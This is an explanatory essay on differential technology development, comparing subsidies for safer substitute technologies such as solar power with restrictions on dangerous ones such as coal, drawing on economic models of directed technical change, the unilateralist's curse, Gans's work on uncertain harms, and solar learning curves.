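# Accelerating a safer rival technology instead of restricting a dangerous one

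## Promotion, restriction and what counts as a safer rival

Some technologies are useful to the people who use them and harmful to others. A coal plant sells electricity to its customers, but its smoke and carbon dioxide reach people who never bought any. Solar panels supply the same grid with much less of this harm, although they produce nothing at night. A government that wants less coal burned can restrict coal power, making it harder or more expensive to use through bans, phase-outs, taxes or licences. Or it can promote solar power, making it better, cheaper or easier to adopt through research money, purchases, standards or lighter rules, and wait for customers to switch. Promotion depends on having a safer rival, meaning a technology that does much the same job as the dangerous one with less harm to others.

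Many rich countries promote clean power and restrict coal at the same time. According to *From OECD to emerging markets*, an analysis by the energy think tank Ember, fast growth in solar and wind is displacing fossil-fuel generation while most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, are closing coal plants. Lempriere (2026) reported in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* that renewables overtook coal in 2025 as the world's largest source of electricity. Because plant closures and cheap solar panels arrived together, the totals don't show how much each contributed to the shift away from coal.

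Some kinds of safety need neither promotion nor restriction, because customers insist on them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet. Three Comets crashed in the first year, the aircraft never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. The danger to passengers was immediate and obvious. When a harm is slow, hard to measure or borne by third parties, as with coal smoke, buyers have no such reason to punish the maker, and Nielsen expects markets to do badly.

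### Differential technology development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the wider policy "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. He argued that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, governments probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, especially one that needs no rare materials or large factories. But they can affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed both slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

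Twenty years later, in *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) took low-emission energy as their model and asked whether the same approach could work for synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. When they announced the paper, they called on funders and regulators to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea but keeps the same content. Bostrom had sorted technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones. Under the later definition, a technology merits support for its effect on the risk from another technology, so a funder has to identify that danger before calling anything a remedy.

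A remedy can work in three ways. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, such as equipment that captures carbon dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, lower the risk without changing its source. Substitute technologies, such as solar power, provide similar benefits with less risk. These categories can overlap. Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors, counts seat belts and airbags as defences in the chapter *Differential Technology Development*, but they could equally be called safety technologies because car makers build them into the car.

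Added safety devices and substitutes differ in what they offer the user. A safety device usually gives its user nothing, so somebody has to enforce its use. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that open only with a code. Sandberg recounts that the military resented them, that installation lagged for many years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. A substitute does the job the user already wanted done. Petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary, whether or not buyers of lamp oil cared about whales. Only substitutes can leave a dangerous technology without customers, and they are the subject from here on. "Substitute technology" is the literature's term for a safer rival.

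### Why some prefer promotion

Part of the case rests on what Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, in the very long run, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Funding can bring one capability forward and leave another neglected, but better instruments and wider understanding eventually make the neglected one achievable with very little effort. Sandberg's examples include the programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991.

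Bostrom offers this as a conjecture and explains how it could fail. Some capability might be too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or people might never develop a technology even though they could. But if the conjecture is even roughly right, a ban on development only delays a technology, and it is the order in which technologies arrive that is worth influencing. Sandberg points out that vaccines did not have to come after long sea voyages. He argues that if they had come first, they would have prevented the pandemics that followed the arrival of European ships in the Americas.

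Bostrom's conjecture is a weaker argument against restriction than it looks. It concerns what people will be able to do, and he adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. States have known how to make chemical weapons for generations, but a treaty keeps these weapons much rarer than they could be. The conjecture also applies to promotion, since a safer rival removes some of the reasons for using the dangerous capability but leaves the capability in the world.

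A stronger argument concerns the number of people who have to agree. Restraint must be unanimous, whereas promotion can start with a single willing funder. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed the problem with a simple model. Each of N agents can carry out a project whose true value to the world is V. All of them want the common good, but none knows V; each has only an estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. Then an agent holds back with probability F(−V), and the probability that at least one of the N agents goes ahead is

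P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose agents make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 when estimating a project's value, and the project is harmful, with a true value of −1. A lone agent goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so rises to about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise whenever several people can act alone and sometimes err, even if none of them is greedy or biased. Treaties can have the reverse problem. If every signatory must ratify, one mistaken refusal blocks a good agreement.

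The same arithmetic helps a good project. If its value is +1, all four agents will wrongly hold back only about once in 1,600 cases. Sandberg concludes that a risk-reducing technology can still be developed when many funders misjudge it, because only some of them, or even one, need to see its worth.

One funder can create a safer rival but cannot make everyone use it, and the harm falls only when users switch. The arithmetic also holds only if the rival really is safer. If it merely looks safer, the unilateralist's curse applies to its promoters again, because more independent funders make it more likely that one of them will fund it by mistake.

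Promotion also wins support more easily than restriction. Sandberg observes that any threat to a field's funding meets great resistance, while new money for desirable research generates excitement. But he acknowledges that established industries fight newcomers too. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. He also expects promotion to fail wherever people see the contest as zero-sum and treat support for one technology as an attack on another. A coal company may well see solar subsidies that way.

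### When bans hold, and what a leaky ban is worth

Sandberg compared more than a dozen attempts to hold back a technology to find what the successful ones had in common. He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many parties are involved in regulating, making or buying it.

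Restricting a technology is easier when it needs visible infrastructure, as nuclear weapons do. Their general secrets got out, but governments could still restrict access to raw materials, processes and key components, and they backed this with political pressure. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, and the bans have held because hardly anyone wanted to do it. A 2006 United States law used a bottleneck by stopping banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Gamblers could get round it, but no large online gambling market aimed at Americans grew up. The American attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s had none of these advantages, and algorithms and code cross borders too easily for export controls to contain them.

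Sandberg also finds that bans restrict research and business more than the technology itself, because researchers and companies mostly work in the open and want to stay within the law. The prohibition of recreational drugs drastically reduced scientific study of them, while production continued and criminal chemists kept inventing new ones. A restriction may therefore remove law-abiding users first and leave the others.

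Sandberg picked the cases behind these conditions as illustrations, so the conditions are better used as a checklist than as a tested theory. Coal power meets only some of them. Its plants are large and easy to see, but demand for electricity is strong and many governments have a say.

Sandberg judged that none of the bans was watertight. Nielsen replies to this kind of pessimism, which he finds in Bostrom's 2002 paper, that a partial solution is still worth having, just as the locks on his house benefit him even though they would not stop a determined burglar. His larger example is nuclear power, which opposition did not stop altogether. There was no direct legislative ban, but opponents plausibly made certain types of nuclear technology so costly to develop that companies left them largely unexplored. He takes no position on whether that was good for humanity. He concludes that public sentiment,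 among other things, can radically change a technology's commercial potential. This is a useful correction for the choice between coal and solar, because a tax or a slow permit for the dangerous technology narrows the safer rival's disadvantage just as a subsidy for the rival does.

Formal models also give some support to imperfectly enforced restrictions. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population, to model a race where some developers gain speed by skipping safety. Sanctions that slowed the unsafe developers generally reduced unsafe conduct, even when the sanctions were not very efficient. Very efficient sanctions could do harm by suppressing useful innovation where the risk was already low. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes a different argument,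 that society learns about a technology both by developing it, which is risky if the results are irreversible, and by waiting, which has a downside because people are impatient. Restraint now preserves the option to stop later if the technology turns out to be harmful, which promoting a rival does not do by itself.

How much remaining use is tolerable depends on the type of harm. Bostrom conceded in 2002 that imperfect enforcement might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach could be terminal with self-replicating machines released into nature. When damage grows with total use, eliminating nine-tenths of that use through a ban or a better product prevents most of the damage, but the same reduction may be worth very little if one user can cause the catastrophe.

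### Who decides what is safer

Nielsen's main objection to differential technology development is that well-informed people disagree about which technologies reduce risk. He reports that people often deny that his examples are ambiguous and then give opposite answers. One example is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s to protect the United States from long-range missiles. Many analysts argued that the shield, though apparently defensive, would undermine the deterrence that kept both sides from attacking, because a country with less to fear from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. Another example is geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, which some people see as part of the answer to climate change. But Bostrom has warned against developing forms of it that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, and Alan Robock, who studies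 the effects of particles in the stratosphere, has identified possible disruption of the Indian monsoon as one of its risks.

Opinions about which technologies to promote also change over time. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now put it on such a list. He wonders how much these judgements depend on whatever danger people are worried about at the time.

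Sandberg admits that foresight often fails. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it to build a stealth bomber. But foresight is sometimes possible, and Sandberg names three circumstances that make it easier. The risk may follow from a defining feature of the technology, as with nuclear weapons, whose destructive power could be predicted from the energy of nuclear reactions long before anyone had built a bomb. The technology may improve in small steps, so that experience with earlier versions carries over. Or it may spread slowly enough for people to observe its effects and respond. He expects foresight to be much harder for general-purpose technologies, whose uses are unpredictable and whose effects are both good and bad.

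This partly answers Nielsen. The missile shield and geoengineering would not replace a dangerous technology already in use, and their value depends heavily on how other states respond. A substitute can at least be compared with the record of the technology it would replace, to see whether it does less harm for the same service. Sandberg thinks it fairly obvious that solar power is roughly positive. Even so, *The low‐carbon risk society*, a review of published research, identifies twelve trade-offs between risks for solar energy alone, some of which shift a danger onto different people. These trade-offs do not show that solar power is as harmful as coal, but they do show that claims that a rival is safer need checking. Refrigerator makers once replaced ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons, which reduced the danger to households but turned out to destroy ozone.

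### What to ask of any safer rival

The first question is whether a safer rival can do the job. Its performance gap is whatever it lacks in quality or cost from the user's point of view. Solar panels, for example, need backup after dark. The next question is whether the rival can become cheap, as solar panels did. Even then, it may not lead to displacement, meaning a fall in the use of the dangerous technology, because cheap solar power could just add to the total energy people consume. The remaining users keep the old technology because of cost, habit, special need or malice. According to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), most new infrastructure in many regions is already clean, and the difficulty is shifting to existing plants, above all coal plants in Asia. It also matters whether the rival is in fact safer when harm to people who neither make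 it nor buy it is included.

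## Why research settles on one technology, and how a subsidy can move it

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries off the heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. From the start, engineers also had designs that used gas as the coolant and others that used heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms contain an extra neutron. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to win, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

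Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced the success of light-water reactors to their head start. The US Navy adopted them early for submarines and developed them heavily. When companies began to build civilian power stations, they invested in the most developed design. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, adds that heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs and would probably have been safer. Canada was the exception and stayed with heavy water.

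This is a case of lock-in, where a technology keeps its lead because it got ahead early. Cowan explains it by dynamic increasing returns, meaning that each reactor built makes the next one cheaper or better. When competing technologies have such returns, economic theory predicts that one will take most of the market, and that it may not be the best one.

Cowan's claim that light water was inferior is harder to establish than his account of how it won. Nobody spent as much on the other designs, so nobody can compare the mature versions. But the history shows that one early buyer with unusual needs can set the direction of an industry. The navy wanted engines for submarines, and civilian utilities ended up with the design it chose. A government that promotes a safer rival wants to do the same on purpose, and it needs to know how much support the rival needs and for how long.

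### How scientists choose what to improve

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) addresses this question with a mathematical model. In the model, an economy makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty input, such as solar and coal power. Workers use machines to produce each input. In every period, each scientist chooses whether to work on clean or dirty machines. If she succeeds, she improves one machine by a fixed proportion and holds a patent on it for one period. Later scientists working on the same type of machine start from the improved version, but those working on the other type gain nothing, because a better coal boiler does not make a better solar cell.

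A scientist goes where she expects the higher profit. If Πc and Πd are the expected profits from clean and dirty research, their ratio is

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

Here η is the chance that a research attempt succeeds, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers in the sector, and A is the average quality of its machines at the end of the previous period. The number α measures how much machines, as opposed to labour, contribute to production.

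The price term favours the backward sector, whose product is scarcer and therefore more expensive. The number of workers represents the size of the market, since an inventor sells more machines where more people use them. The quality term favours the advanced sector, because a 10% improvement adds more to a good machine than to a poor one.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily users swap one technology for another when relative prices change. With an elasticity of 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of dirty power raises the use of clean power relative to dirty by about 3%. Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With substitutes, so many workers and customers move to the better technology that research follows them. The dirty sector starts ahead, so it attracts all the scientists,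 and their improvements keep attracting them. Without government intervention, dirty output grows without limit and the quality of the environment eventually reaches zero, from which it cannot recover, a point Acemoglu and colleagues call an environmental disaster.

### How large a subsidy, and for how long

In the paper's illustration, α is 1/3, the elasticity is 3, and research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors. A sector improves by 10% per five-year period when all the scientists work in it.

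Suppose clean machines are half as good as dirty ones. The clean input then costs about 59% more, which makes the price term 2. The quality term is one half, so the two cancel, leaving the size of the market. The clean sector employs only about 40% as many workers as the dirty one. After a small correction for the progress dirty technology makes during the period, a scientist can expect 38 cents from clean research for every dollar from dirty research.

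A government can change her mind by topping up clean profits. With these numbers, the subsidy rate q has to satisfy

q > 1.1^(1/3) × (Ad/Ac)^(4/3) − 1

which comes to about 160% of clean profits. At that rate a scientist moves even if she expects all her colleagues to stay with dirty technology. This matters because, at an elasticity this high, clean research becomes more attractive as more people do it, so a smaller subsidy might work or fail depending on what scientists expect of each other.

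The government can end the subsidy once clean machines are about 2.4% better than dirty ones, because clean research is then more profitable without it. Clean machines are still 3% worse after seven periods of subsidy but 7% better after eight, so the subsidy can end then. The rate can also fall along the way, to about 56% by the start of the fifth period.

If clean machines start at a quarter of the quality of dirty ones, the subsidy must begin above about 555% and last fifteen periods. The table also lists how many periods the economy needs, after the switch, to grow as much as it would otherwise have grown in one.

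| Clean quality relative to dirty | Expected clean profit per dollar of dirty profit | Starting subsidy, as a share of clean profits | Periods of subsidy | Periods to achieve one period's normal growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | $0.66 | above 51% | 4 | 2 |
| Half | $0.38 | above 160% | 8 | 3 |
| A quarter | $0.15 | above 555% | 15 | 5 |

These figures show why delay makes the subsidy more expensive. While the government waits, dirty technology improves by 10% per period and clean technology stands still. In a little over seven periods, a clean technology that was half as good as the dirty one becomes only a quarter as good. Each period of delay therefore makes the subsidy about one period longer, and the starting rate rises much faster than the length.

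Acemoglu and colleagues also estimated how much delay reduces welfare, measured as an equivalent cut in consumption in every period. Postponing the best policy by ten years reduced welfare by between 0.04% and 8.5%. The high figure comes from an elasticity of 10 and a planner who discounts the future by only 0.1% a year, and the low one from an elasticity of 3 and a discount rate of 1.5%. Delay does more harm when clean technology is the better substitute, because a society that is about to drop its dirty machines almost completely has little use for the improvements it made to them in the meantime. The range is so wide that the model gives little guidance on the size of the loss from a ten-year delay. The direction of the effect is more certain, since it follows from each sector building on its own past.

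### When a temporary subsidy is enough

Moving all the scientists to clean research does not necessarily reduce pollution. Dirty output then falls only if the elasticity is above 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in the example.

Inputs with an elasticity at or above this threshold are strong substitutes. Once research has moved, better clean machines draw workers away from the dirty sector faster than the growing economy increases its demand for dirty inputs. With an elasticity of 3, each 10% improvement in clean machines eventually cuts dirty output by about 9%. A temporary research subsidy can then prevent the disaster if the environment starts in good enough condition. The starting condition matters because dirty production continues throughout the transition, and in the example the subsidy alone takes forty years.

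When the elasticity of substitution is between 1 and 1.5, the inputs are weak substitutes, and only permanent intervention can prevent the disaster. A temporary subsidy still moves all research to clean technology, but progress there makes the whole economy richer, which increases demand for the dirty input too. With an elasticity of 1.2, dirty output keeps growing by about 1.9% per period even though nobody is improving dirty machines.

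The prospects are worse still if the clean and dirty inputs are complements. The economy then needs both in something like fixed proportions, so it cannot grow in the long run unless dirty production grows too, and the only way to avoid disaster is to end growth. Scientists will work on the clean input without a subsidy, because they first work on whichever input lags and then divide themselves between the two.

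The prospects for promotion therefore depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate. They argue that it should be high for energy, since renewable power provides the same services as fossil power if people can store and transport it efficiently. With an elasticity of 10, the clean sector supplies 90% of all inputs within 30 years under the best policy. With an elasticity of 3, this takes more than a century even if research switches immediately. Because solar power's ability to replace fossil power depends partly on storage, money spent on batteries may displace as much fossil power as money spent on panels.

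In a variant of the model, the clean technology is an added safety device rather than a substitute for the dirty one. Scientists can either make machines more productive or make the same machines pollute less, as a filter on a coal plant does. Subsidies for the cleaner machines can still prevent the disaster, but they have to be permanent because a filter cannot replace the plant it cleans. They also slow growth by taking scientists away from improving productivity.

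Scarcity can sometimes reduce the need for government intervention. If the dirty input uses up a resource such as oil, the resource's rising price shrinks the market for dirty machines and pushes scientists towards clean ones. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that this will help much with coal, which is so plentiful that it won't run short for a long time.

### Why they want a tax as well

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the best policy combines a research subsidy with a carbon tax, because there are two separate problems to correct. People who burn coal ignore the damage they do to others, and a carbon tax makes them pay for it. Scientists ignore the help their inventions give to later scientists, and a carbon tax doesn't reward them for that help.

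A tax alone could do both jobs, because shrinking the market for dirty machines also discourages research on them. But it would have to be much higher than in the combined policy, initially 40 times as high with an elasticity of 10 and a discount rate of 1.5%. Such a tax makes people give up cheap dirty energy before clean technology is ready to replace it. In the paper's illustrations, relying on the tax alone cost 1% to 3% of consumption.

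The illustrations used rough values for the whole world. In *Transition to Clean Technology* (2016), Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues tried to estimate a similar model from records of American energy firms between 1975 and 2004. According to MIT News' *Power play*, these 1,576 firms produced 70% of US energy patents. In the new model, clean and dirty technologies compete product by product. An improvement usually moves a technology up one step, but occasionally a clean invention overtakes the dirty leader in a single jump.

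The patents confirmed that dirty technology was well ahead. Clean-energy firms had the larger stock of patents in only about 13% of industries. The average gap was 39% in those industries and 76% in the ones where dirty-energy firms led. With no policy, clean research in the model soon dwindles to nothing and the temperature rises by 11 degrees Celsius over 200 years.

The best policy begins with a very large research subsidy, which falls almost to zero after about 50 years. The carbon tax starts low, rises to nearly 90% over some 130 years and then disappears. Together, the subsidy and the tax keep warming below 2 degrees. A government that could use only the tax would have to raise it above 300%, and the loss would equal a permanent 1.9% cut in consumption. Starting the combined policy 50 years late would cause a loss equal to a 1.7% cut.

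The loss from delay is surprisingly small, partly because people consume more during the 50 years without intervention. After those 50 years, the gap between the technologies is so wide that a quick switch is no longer worthwhile, and the best remaining policy takes about 300 years to complete the transition. The estimate also leaves out sudden climate thresholds. When Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that carbon did five times as much damage, the loss from the same delay rose to about 12.5%. Their measurement of the gap is also dated, because their data end in 2004.

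Their test of existing American policy is more relevant to the choice between promotion and restriction. Federal money paid for 49% of research at the clean firms and 11% at the dirty ones, which they treat as a 43% subsidy for clean research. Without a carbon tax, that subsidy was too small to shift research to clean technology, and the eventual loss of welfare was close to 100%. With a 23% carbon tax, the same subsidy was enough, and the loss fell to 1.2%. A subsidy below the threshold may pay for some research and still leave the dirty technology in the lead, but adding a moderate restriction can make that subsidy sufficient.

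### What car makers did

Patents from the car industry show that research responds to prices. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues collected car patents from 80 countries over several decades, counting electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and the internal combustion engine as dirty. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, taxes included, patented more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones.

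They also found the self-reinforcement that the models assume. A firm with a history of clean patents was more likely to produce more of them, and the same was true of dirty patents. Other firms' inventions had a similar influence. So the petrol engine led in research as well as sales, and knowing that electric cars pollute less was not enough to change the direction of a firm's research.

This is good evidence that prices influence what gets invented and that past invention in a technology leads to more of it. It is weaker evidence for research subsidies, because it comes from differences in fuel prices. A higher fuel tax is a restriction, and it shifted research on its own. John Van Reenen, an economist who worked on the patent study, told MIT News that he might be more optimistic about carbon taxes than Acemoglu and colleagues, though he agreed with them about large early investment in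 clean energy.

### When nobody knows which technology is harmful

In these models, everyone knows from the start which technology causes the damage. In a paper revised in 2025, Gans asks what a regulator should do when two new technologies compete and either might turn out to be harmful. The debate about AI prompted the question, but his model applies to any technology with many uses.

Some sectors of the economy are better suited to technology A and others to technology B. Research takes place over two periods, and each success raises a technology's quality by one step. Each technology is either harmless or does a fixed amount of harm wherever people use it. Suppose each step of quality is worth 1 and the harm, if any, is 1.5. A harmful technology is then not worth using after one step, when its benefit is 1, but is worth using after two, when its benefit is 2.

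Gans's central assumption is that people discover the harm only by using the technology. Let μ be the probability of harm as judged beforehand and I the share of sectors that adopt the technology. If no harm appears during the first period, the regulator revises the probability to

μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + (1 − μ)]

Suppose μ, the initial probability that a technology is harmful, is 0.4, and half of the sectors adopt it. A harmful technology would then escape notice half the time, so the chance that it is harmful and nobody notices is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The chance that it is harmless is 0.6. If no harm is noticed, the probability that it is harmful falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. It would fall to zero if every sector had used the technology without trouble, and stay at 0.4 if none had used it. Because an unused technology produces no evidence about its safety, buying some of a supposedly safer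 rival helps show whether it is safe.

Now suppose that only A made progress in the first period and that it proved harmful. Gans finds that moving research to B can then be a mistake, although many people would recommend it. If the next round of research improves only A, society gets a technology worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If it improves only B, society gets a first version of a technology that may also be harmful, with an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4. More than half of the scientists should then keep working on A, although some should still try B. Gans calls this "doubling down", which means making the harmful technology so useful that it is worth having despite the harm.

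With these numbers, B deserves most of the research when the probability that it is harmful is below one third. At a probability of 0.25, for example, a first version of B is worth 0.625. If B is known to be harmless, it always deserves most of the research. So Gans and Acemoglu disagree less than they first seem to. Research should move to a rival when people have good reason to think it safe, as they do with solar power's carbon emissions. Doubling down makes sense when people mostly just hope the rival is safe.

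Gans's model also includes an argument for promotion that is unrelated to harm. Scientists working on a promising technology share its rewards, and each newcomer considers the average reward, not how little one more person adds to the chance of success. Too many therefore join the leading technology, so even a regulator who likes that technology may still want to move a few people off it. Gans takes this distortion from earlier work by Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani, who identified it in 2021.

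### Bans, taxes and liability

Gans then compares four ways of dealing with a technology that has proved harmful. A ban on research ranks last because it lets people keep using the existing version, whose harms outweigh its benefits, and stops anyone from improving the technology enough to reverse that. A ban on use does better because it removes the existing version from the market.

A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, and often better. Both keep people from using the one-step version, but if research brings the technology to two steps, people can pay the tax and still be better off using it. A ban would deny them that benefit, and scientists who foresaw the ban would never do the research.

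In practice, though, a government can probably impose the tax only on technologies already known to be harmful. Suppose that A has proved harmful, that B's revised probability of being harmful is 0.25, and that both have reached two steps. Users of A pay for their harm, while users of B pay nothing, although B's expected harm is 0.375. Because the tax leaves out that expected harm, only 20% of sectors choose A, when 23.5% should.

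Liability avoids this problem by making those responsible pay for harm after it occurs. Users of B know they may have to pay, so they take the risk into account before anyone has proved it. Here liability leads to exactly the right division between A and B. Gans concludes that it never does worse than the tax, even if courts cannot collect more than a technology earns. He admits, however, that it is fairly optimistic to assume governments can impose liability in practice, and that bans are easier to impose.

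This ranking suggests that restricting the dangerous technology is a risky way to help a safer rival, because a restriction that covers only the known danger also helps every untested alternative, including the bad ones.

### Harm that nobody can undo or pay for

Gans's conclusions depend on the harm being moderate, meaning small enough for a second step of progress to outweigh it. He accepts that bans become more attractive when the harm is larger. If the harm were 10 instead of 1.5, a harmful technology would be worth −8 even after two steps, so doubling down would make no sense. A first trial of an unknown technology would have an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.

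Irreversible harm weakens the case for trying both technologies, even if the harm is not enormous. In the model, trying both is reasonable because firms can switch freely in the second period, and the harm stops when they do. Suppose instead that a harm of 1.5 in the first period recurs in the second, whether or not anyone still uses the technology. The expected value of using it in the first period then falls from 0.4 to 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, before counting the value of what the regulator learns. That learning is also worth less, because abandoning the technology no longer ends the damage. Gans notes that irreversibility can change the value of learning but leaves the question to later work.

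When harm is slow to appear, its early absence is weaker evidence of safety. His formula treats a first period without detected harm as evidence of safety, in proportion to how widely people used the technology. That is reasonable if harm usually shows up quickly. But if a harmful technology has only a 5% chance of being detected in that period, finding no harm lowers the probability that it is harmful from 40% to about 39%. Chlorofluorocarbons were in refrigerators for decades before anyone connected them with the ozone layer, so their wide use without complaints was very little evidence that they were safe.

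Liability fails for a different reason: it works only if somebody can pay and somebody can sue. Take the harm of 10 again, and suppose a technology earns 1, which is also the most a court can collect from its makers and users. They expect to pay 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and so to gain 0.6 by going ahead, while society expects to lose 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. If the damage is too diffuse for a court to trace, or if it destroys the victims and the courts along with the company, the makers and users expect to pay nothing. A ban or a licence acts before the harm, so it does not depend on anyone being left to sue or pay. It still has to meet the conditions Sandberg found for successful bans, such as that inspectors can see the technology.

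The assumption that matters most for promotion is that people learn only through use. Gans also considers what he calls lab learning, in which research itself can reveal the harm. The same formula then applies, with the share of scientists working on a technology in place of the share of sectors using it. If half of the scientists work on a technology and find nothing wrong, the probability of harm falls from 40% to 25%. This gives a regulator a reason to be cautious about early adoption and to pay for research that looks for harm first. When the harm would be irreversible, research is a much better way to discover it than use, as long as the research is not itself dangerous.

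## Solar power: how purchases made a safer technology cheap

Governments can subsidize research to improve a safer rival technology. They can also buy the technology while it is still too expensive, or pay other people to buy it. Solar panels are the best-documented example. According to Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*, a panel cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 (in 2019 dollars), when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts in total. By 2019 the price had fallen to $0.38 per watt, and the total had grown to almost 580,000 megawatts.

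### The learning curve

For many products, unit cost falls by a similar percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. This regularity is called a learning curve, and its usual formula is

C(X) = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−b)

Here X is cumulative output, the total number of units made so far, and C₀ is the unit cost when cumulative output is X₀. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) reports that the cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% per doubling since the 1970s, so 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Between 1976 and 2019, prices fell 279-fold over about 21 doublings, which gives a slightly steeper fall of 24% per doubling.

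Suppose a safer rival's cost falls 20% each time its cumulative output doubles, while the dangerous technology's cost stays the same. If the rival starts out ten times as expensive, it needs about 10.3 doublings to close the gap, which is a roughly 1,280-fold rise in cumulative output. If it starts out only twice as expensive, it needs 3.1 doublings, an 8.6-fold rise.

Until then, somebody has to pay the difference on every unit. If the dangerous technology costs c per unit and the rival starts at 2c, the total extra cost is

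∫ [2c(X/X₀)^(−b) − c] dX ≈ 2.1 × c × X₀

with X running from X₀ to 8.6X₀. If c is $1 per watt and the world has already made one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of the rival, the bill comes to about $2.1 billion. It depends heavily on the size of the gap and the rate of learning.

| Rival's starting cost | Fall in cost per doubling | Rise in cumulative output needed | Total extra cost, in multiples of c × X₀ |
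|---|---|---|---|
| 2c | 20% | 8.6-fold | 2.1 |
| 2c | 10% | 96-fold | 16 |
| 10c | 20% | 1,280-fold | 590 |
| 10c | 10% | 3.8 million-fold | 680,000 |

Halving the learning rate makes the smaller gap about seven times as expensive to close and the larger one impractical to close. A programme can also look close to success with most of its spending still to come. In the third row, more than half of the 590 is spent after the rival's cost has fallen to 2c, because sales are by then so large.

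### A chain of buyers

Solar panels were sold to a series of markets, so no single buyer had to pay the whole cost of developing them. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, describes each market as larger than the last, with buyers less willing to pay a high price. The first market was for satellites, and in the 1960s and 1970s the US space programme and the Department of Defense bought more than half of the world's panels. Electricity was so hard to obtain in orbit that panels could compete there even at more than $200 per kilowatt-hour, at least a thousand times the American wholesale price when Nemet wrote.

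From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, the United States spent over a billion dollars on solar research. Almost all of the 20 most important improvements in the technology date from those ten years, and most were American. Public laboratories and universities mattered more than manufacturers at this stage, and they made 10 of the 16 advances in the record efficiency of laboratory cells after 1980. By 1980, a panel cost $29.07 per watt to make, in 2015 dollars, according to Kavlak and colleagues.

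Then energy prices fell and governments lost interest. The industry kept growing because it had other customers, such as telephone companies with remote relay stations, owners of houses far from the grid, and makers of calculators, watches and toys. They needed no subsidy because the panels were worth the price to them. Nemet considers solar power lucky because many technologies have no such customers to sustain them when government support falls.

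Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. The government announced that the subsidy would shrink to zero over ten years, so manufacturers could plan. Nemet thinks this worked better than California's generous incentives of the early 1980s, which could disappear suddenly, because a large factory pays off only if its owner can count on years of sales. The cost of an installation in Japan fell by more than 65% over the following decade, according to MacroPolo, a think tank. Worldwide, the cost of making a panel had fallen to $4.08 per watt by 2001.

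Germany followed in 2000 with a feed-in tariff, which guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed, high price for their electricity. The tariff quadrupled the market, according to *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019), a summary of Nemet's book. German engineering firms also began to make machines specifically for solar factories.

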